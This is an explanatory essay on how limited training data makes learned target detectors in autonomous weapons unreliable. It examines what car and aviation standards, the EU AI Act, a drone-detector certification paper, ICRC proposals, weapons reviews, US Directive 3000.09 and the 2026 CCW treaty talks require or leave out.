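Some limits still help because they reduce the number of chances to go wrong. Suppose an autonomous weapon wrongly selects 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles it encounters. In half an hour over 4 square kilometres it encounters 20 of them, so the expected number of wrong selections is 0.2. In a full day over 400 square kilometres with the same density of traffic, it encounters 4,800 times as many, and the expected number is 960. If some unforeseen change raises the error rate to 20 per cent, the expected number for the short mission rises to four. A cap of two engagements per mission would limit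 wrongful attacks to at most two at any error rate. Like the "safety envelope" for a delivery robot, the cap works even if nobody understands how the detector fails, though a single wrongful attack can kill many people.

### Testing and human error

Thorough testing does not make such limits unnecessary. It suffices for the detector above the factory's conveyor belt, where the fixed lamp and the single kind of part already limit its use. Open country requires far more testing. By the rule of three, a team needs about 3,000 independent cases without an error to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, an error rate below one in 1,000. To claim this for each of 60 combinations of conditions, it needs about 180,000 cases. An enemy can also change the conditions after the tests, for example by covering trucks with nets or building decoys.

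Another reply is that the detector only has to be better than the people it replaces. Russia's delegate made a similar claim in September 2026. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he told other governments that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can significantly reduce harmful effects in war.

If that is true of a particular weapon, refusing to use it costs lives. But a lower average error rate does not justify using it everywhere. Suppose soldiers misidentify 4 per cent of vehicles in any weather, while a detector misidentifies 1 per cent on clear ground and 30 per cent in snow. If 5 per cent of the vehicles appear in snow, the detector's average is

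0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30% = 2.45%,

which is better than the soldiers' 4 per cent. An army that uses the detector on clear ground and soldiers in snow does better still, with 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 4% = 1.15%. So the comparison with people can itself be a reason for a limit, provided that somebody has measured both in snow.

People are not fully predictable either. The operator in the Tempe crash was looking at her phone, so a human supervisor is a poor sole safeguard. But society restricts people too. Aviation authorities license pilots for particular types of aircraft, and armies give soldiers rules on when they may fire. People also tend to make different mistakes from one another, whereas copies of a frozen detector fail on the same inputs. If the first snow of the winter makes one copy fail, most of the others will probably fail the same day.

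### Standards for cars and aircraft

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, mainly concerns malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. Its companion, ISO 21448 (2022), covers systems that work as built but still cause harm because they are not capable enough. A detector that misses a pedestrian against low sun is a typical case.

Under ISO 21448, engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and try to shrink both hazardous groups. For known hazardous scenarios, they identify triggering conditions such as glare or heavy rain, test the system under them, and improve the system or restrict its use, for example by having it switch off in heavy rain. To find unknown ones, they test the system over long and varied driving, partly in simulation, and monitor it after release.

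This procedure would reveal that a rainy season had not been tested, because rain is an obvious triggering condition. A factor that nobody listed is found only if it occurs during the drives and causes a visible error. If a hazardous condition occurs at random about once in 100,000 kilometres, there is a 37 per cent chance that it will not occur during a test drive of that length.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a publicly available specification rather than a full standard, applies the same thinking to machine learning in road vehicles. Developers describe the inputs that the learned component has to handle, derive requirements for the dataset from that description, and check the dataset against them. They design, verify and maintain the dataset much as they would software. A truck team that followed the specification would have to explain why a detector for year-round use had pictures from only one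 season. If the team's description of the inputs left out dust on the lens, the dataset could pass every check without including any pictures taken through a dusty lens.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) similarly asks applicants, in its guidance on machine learning, to define an operational design domain for the learned component, show that their data are complete and representative for that domain, and keep the test data independent of the training data. EASA also wants a monitor that alerts users when inputs leave the range for which the tests are valid. The monitor could catch a factor nobody listed if it flags the resulting pictures as unusual. But monitoring methods can accept an unfamiliar picture or overlook an object the detector missed.

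None of these documents gives a number of pictures that would count as enough, and nobody has a formula for it.

### Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 turns some of these expectations into legal duties for high-risk systems, which include safety components in the management of road traffic. One example would be a commercial detector that finds stopped vehicles on a mountain road and switches on the warning signs.

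Article 10 requires the company's training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect where and how people will use the system, to the extent that the purpose requires. The company has to identify gaps in its data and work out how to deal with them. If it trained the detector only on summer data and sells it for year-round use in the Alps, it breaks this article.

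Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life, and the provider must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. A single average could hide a high miss rate in fog. Article 13 partly addresses this by requiring the instructions to also name known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy.

These duties depend on the purpose the company declares. Instead of collecting snowy pictures, it can state in the instructions that the detector is not meant for snow, but this keeps drivers safe only if the road operator switches to something else when it snows. The instructions do not have to list a factor that nobody could have foreseen.

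The duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists itself, such as traffic management, and the later one is for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Articles 10 and 15 do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but the EU has to take these requirements into account when it writes new rules under its vehicle and aviation laws.

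The Act also excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. If the truck team works only for an army, neither article applies to its detector. If it sells the same detector to the police to watch roads, the exclusion doesn't cover that use, but the Act's strict duties apply only if the use counts as high-risk.

### A drone detector from scenario to dataset

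*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues, 2024) describes how engineers in Toulouse tried to follow such a process from start to finish, using EASA's guidance and the draft of an aviation standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. Their system guards a sensitive site against small drones. A radar finds moving objects, and a camera with a learned detector checks whether they are drones.

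They turned scenarios from experts into operating conditions for the whole system, then translated those into conditions that a program can check on an image.

| Step | What the engineers wrote down |
|---|---|
| One scenario | A clear winter afternoon in a European town. A drone 50 centimetres wide comes from the left, 450 metres away, at 1 metre per second, with the sun in view. |
| Operating conditions (selection) | Drones with two or four rotors, 0.5 to 1 metre in size; town, suburb or countryside; 6 am to 10 pm; sunny to slightly cloudy |
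| Image conditions (selection) | Limits on object size, average brightness and fineness of the background; objects spread evenly over the picture |
| Requirements for the detector | 80 or 90 per cent of classifications correct, depending on distance; less than 20 per cent false alarms; an answer within 50 milliseconds |

Comparing the image conditions with the dataset revealed that 70 per cent of the objects in the original pictures lay in a narrow area in the middle. A detector trained on these pictures might have learned to detect drones mainly there and missed those entering from the side. The radar is supposed to point the camera at the drone, but Belcaid and colleagues did not want to depend on that.

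To correct the bias, a program surrounded each picture with copies of that picture or with background pictures, then cut out a randomly placed window of 640 by 640 pixels that still contained the drone. This spread the drones' positions evenly within the frame. The engineers also pasted drones onto other backgrounds, varied the brightness and produced pictures with up to four drones. The final dataset was more than three times as large as the first.

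Because the conditions are written down, readers can also find faults that the engineers seem to have overlooked. In a European winter it is dark long before 10 pm, so the permitted hours include night, but the listed lighting runs only from sunny to slightly cloudy. Either the hours are too long or the lighting list is too short. The size condition allows 20 to 400 square pixels, with 95 per cent of objects below 100. The dataset check found that almost 95 per cent of the boxes were smaller than 100 by 100 pixels, which is 10,000 square pixels. The engineers probably meant the length of a side in both places, but as written, the check does not show that the dataset meets the condition. One requirement limits the rate of "non missed" drones to below 20 per cent, which a detector that found nothing would satisfy. The engineers presumably meant the miss rate.

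A further problem is that Belcaid and colleagues split the data into training, validation and test sets after making the altered copies. They do not mention keeping all copies of a picture in one set. If they did not, the detector may have trained on the same drones against the same sky that appear in its test set. They themselves note that several pictures of one intrusion are not independent.

The process also can't make an intruder stay within the operating conditions. The site's owner can decide not to install the system near an airport, and the engineers propose banning such installations because distant aeroplanes look like drones. But the intruder chooses the drone, and could pick one with fixed wings, which is outside the listed types, or a green one, which may disappear against grass. The engineers do count the green drone among the rare cases that need explicit attention.

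In *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions*, Belcaid and colleagues describe what they call a partial process under the draft standard, but despite the title they report no certificate. They publish processing times but no measured miss rate. They leave for future work both a program that recognises conditions outside the ODD and safeguards elsewhere in the system. They expect independent safeguards that don't use machine learning to be hard to find, because the whole task depends on interpreting images.

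### Limits on targets, area and time

Since 2021, the ICRC has proposed that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on the types of target, the area and duration of use, the number of attacks, and the situations of use, such as restricting them to places without civilians.

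Each limit removes some of the variation that causes learned detectors to fail. A half-hour mission begins and ends in much the same light. A small area contains fewer kinds of background and vehicle, and commanders can have someone look at it first. But the team can test for the remaining conditions only if it knows roughly where the mission will take place, and its tests will not cover even a short mission if there is unexpected fog.

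The most specific limit is on targets. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other things become military objectives only through their use or location. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. A picture of the bus does not show when its status changes.

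A weapon that attacks whatever the truck team's detector marks would fail this test, because the class "truck" includes civilian trucks. Applying the limit would reveal that mistake before anybody tested the detector. A weapon using a tank detector that confuses tanks with bulldozers in snow would still pass, because tanks are permitted targets and the error is in recognising them.

The proposed ban on targeting people covers any weapon whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk to civilians and to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. "Surrendering" is even harder to specify than "pedestrian" because it depends on what someone intends and how others understand it, and a training set can show only some of the ways people express it.

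*Known Unknowns* (2021), a report by Arthur Holland Michel for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), explains why such limits are hard to replace with better engineering. Military systems will meet data that is incomplete, poor or falsified by an enemy, and conditions unlike those in training. People can foresee these kinds of failure, but not exactly when one will occur or what the system will then do. The truck team, for example, knows that some unlisted factor will one day raise its miss rate, but it doesn't know which flight to cancel.

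A rule that bans unpredictable weapons would permit almost every weapon if a commander only had to foresee the kind of failure, but hardly any weapon with a learned detector if the commander had to foresee each instance. Limits on area, duration and the number of attacks allow a standard between these two, because they let a commander state the worst outcome without knowing its cause.

### Weapons reviews and US Directive 3000.09

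Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already obliges its parties to review new weapons. While developing or acquiring one, a state has to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The reviewer therefore has to ask what the circumstances are and whether anybody has tested the weapon in them. A reviewer could approve a weapon for the dry season only, but could not restrict its use in conditions that neither the reviewer nor the testers thought of.

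States carry out these reviews themselves and seldom publish them, and not all of them are bound by Article 36. Türkiye, for example, is not a party to the protocol. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, it told other governments in September 2026 that each state would conduct legal reviews under its own obligations.

The scope of legal reviews is also becoming less clear. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari examines the definition that governments agreed on in September 2026, which describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can find and attack a target without an operator's intervention. Earlier drafts had required the components to be functionally integrated. Sari argues that the new wording could include sensors and analysis programs that only might feed into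 an attack, so states may have to review them too. The chair of the talks maintained that the meaning had not changed. If Sari is right, the truck team's detector could need a legal review once an army connects its output to a missile on another aircraft, and the reviewers would have a reason to ask for its training data.

An initial review is of limited use for a detector that its developers keep retraining. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the international talks, says that states should review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. That would cover a new version trained on 500 added dusk pictures, if somebody notices that its results at noon have changed. It is less clear whether the clause covers moving an unchanged weapon from a desert to a snowy province, although the error rate may rise much more. The clause refers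 to modifications of the weapon or its anticipated effects, so a state could argue either way about a change of place.

The United States, which is also not a party to Additional Protocol I, has its own policy in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 revision requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The military must test autonomous weapons in realistic operating environments and against opponents who take countermeasures. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time frame and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or stop or request further input. Senior officials review most new types of autonomous weapon before development and again before use. The directive also repeats the department's AI principles, which include using auditable methods and data sources.

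If the military expects to fight in a season that has not been tested, these tests should catch the gap. The requirement to account for countermeasures goes further than most civil rules, because testers must look for changes that somebody might make on purpose. But the directive does not restrict weapons to particular kinds of target or ban attacks on people. It leaves the limits on area and time to commanders, who may know little about what the training set contained. Senior officials can also waive their own review in urgent cases, when forces are most likely to be fighting somewhere unfamiliar.

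### The treaty talks in 2026

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which bans or restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) does most of the drafting, and the parties decide by consensus. By 2023, the group already wanted states to limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*.

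The December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems lists limits on "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements" as a way to keep a weapon's effects foreseeable. It would confine weapons to a defined perimeter and prohibit their use if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. It also calls for states to test weapons, including through realistic simulations, and to prevent or reduce unintended bias, "including bias in data sets".

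Only the clause on bias directly concerns training data. The draft does not define "bias", so a state could read the clause as covering a dataset in which nearly all trucks appear at noon, or as covering only unequal treatment of groups of people. Because most of these provisions use "should", Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement by a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, urged governments to turn the text into a legally binding instrument.

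By July 2026 the draft had become stricter in one respect. According to the ICRC, it called for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments" and required target identification to be adequately predictable and reliable. Variation matters for learned detectors because a realistic test on one afternoon can still cover too few conditions. But the draft no longer restricted use to military objectives by nature.

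The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the report is not binding, and the United States had sought more flexibility in it, including on human judgement. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), governments removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, as well as to design and development.

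The second deletion matters for training data because the truck team determines the data's coverage during development. A commander who receives the finished detector can only limit its use to fit that coverage. Traceability would have helped, because the commander could then have asked which conditions the training set contained.

The report still calls for people to be able to understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects "in different circumstances", according to the United Nations transcript of the group's chair addressing governments afterwards. A state that has never tested a weapon in rain can hardly claim to understand its effects in rain. The chair also said that the report specifies how people are to exercise control and judgement. Human Rights Watch does not list the limits on area and duration or the clause on data sets among the deletions. This is weak evidence that they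 survived, since the list covers only the main changes.

According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained shortly before the definition was adopted that a weapon counts as autonomous if people give it a class of targets and it determines for itself which objects to attack. The definition therefore covers a weapon with a detector for the class "tank", but may not cover one that personnel send against a particular formation they have identified. It also requires that no operator intervenes, so it leaves out software like Project Maven as long as a person decides on each target, although a detector with gaps in its training data can mislead that person too.

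At the same session, Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share training data sets. If other states take the same view, they will be unable to check what one another's training data covers and will have to rely on the test results other governments choose to publish.

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on binding rules. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports. The expert group will draft an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

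Neither AP nor A News reports a decision about training data or conditions of use, and a decision about the next two years of talks would not have to address either. The experts could restore the deleted words on predictability and add a requirement to record what the training data covered. But any one of the 128 parties can block such a change, and Russia and the United States pressed for weaker wording in September.
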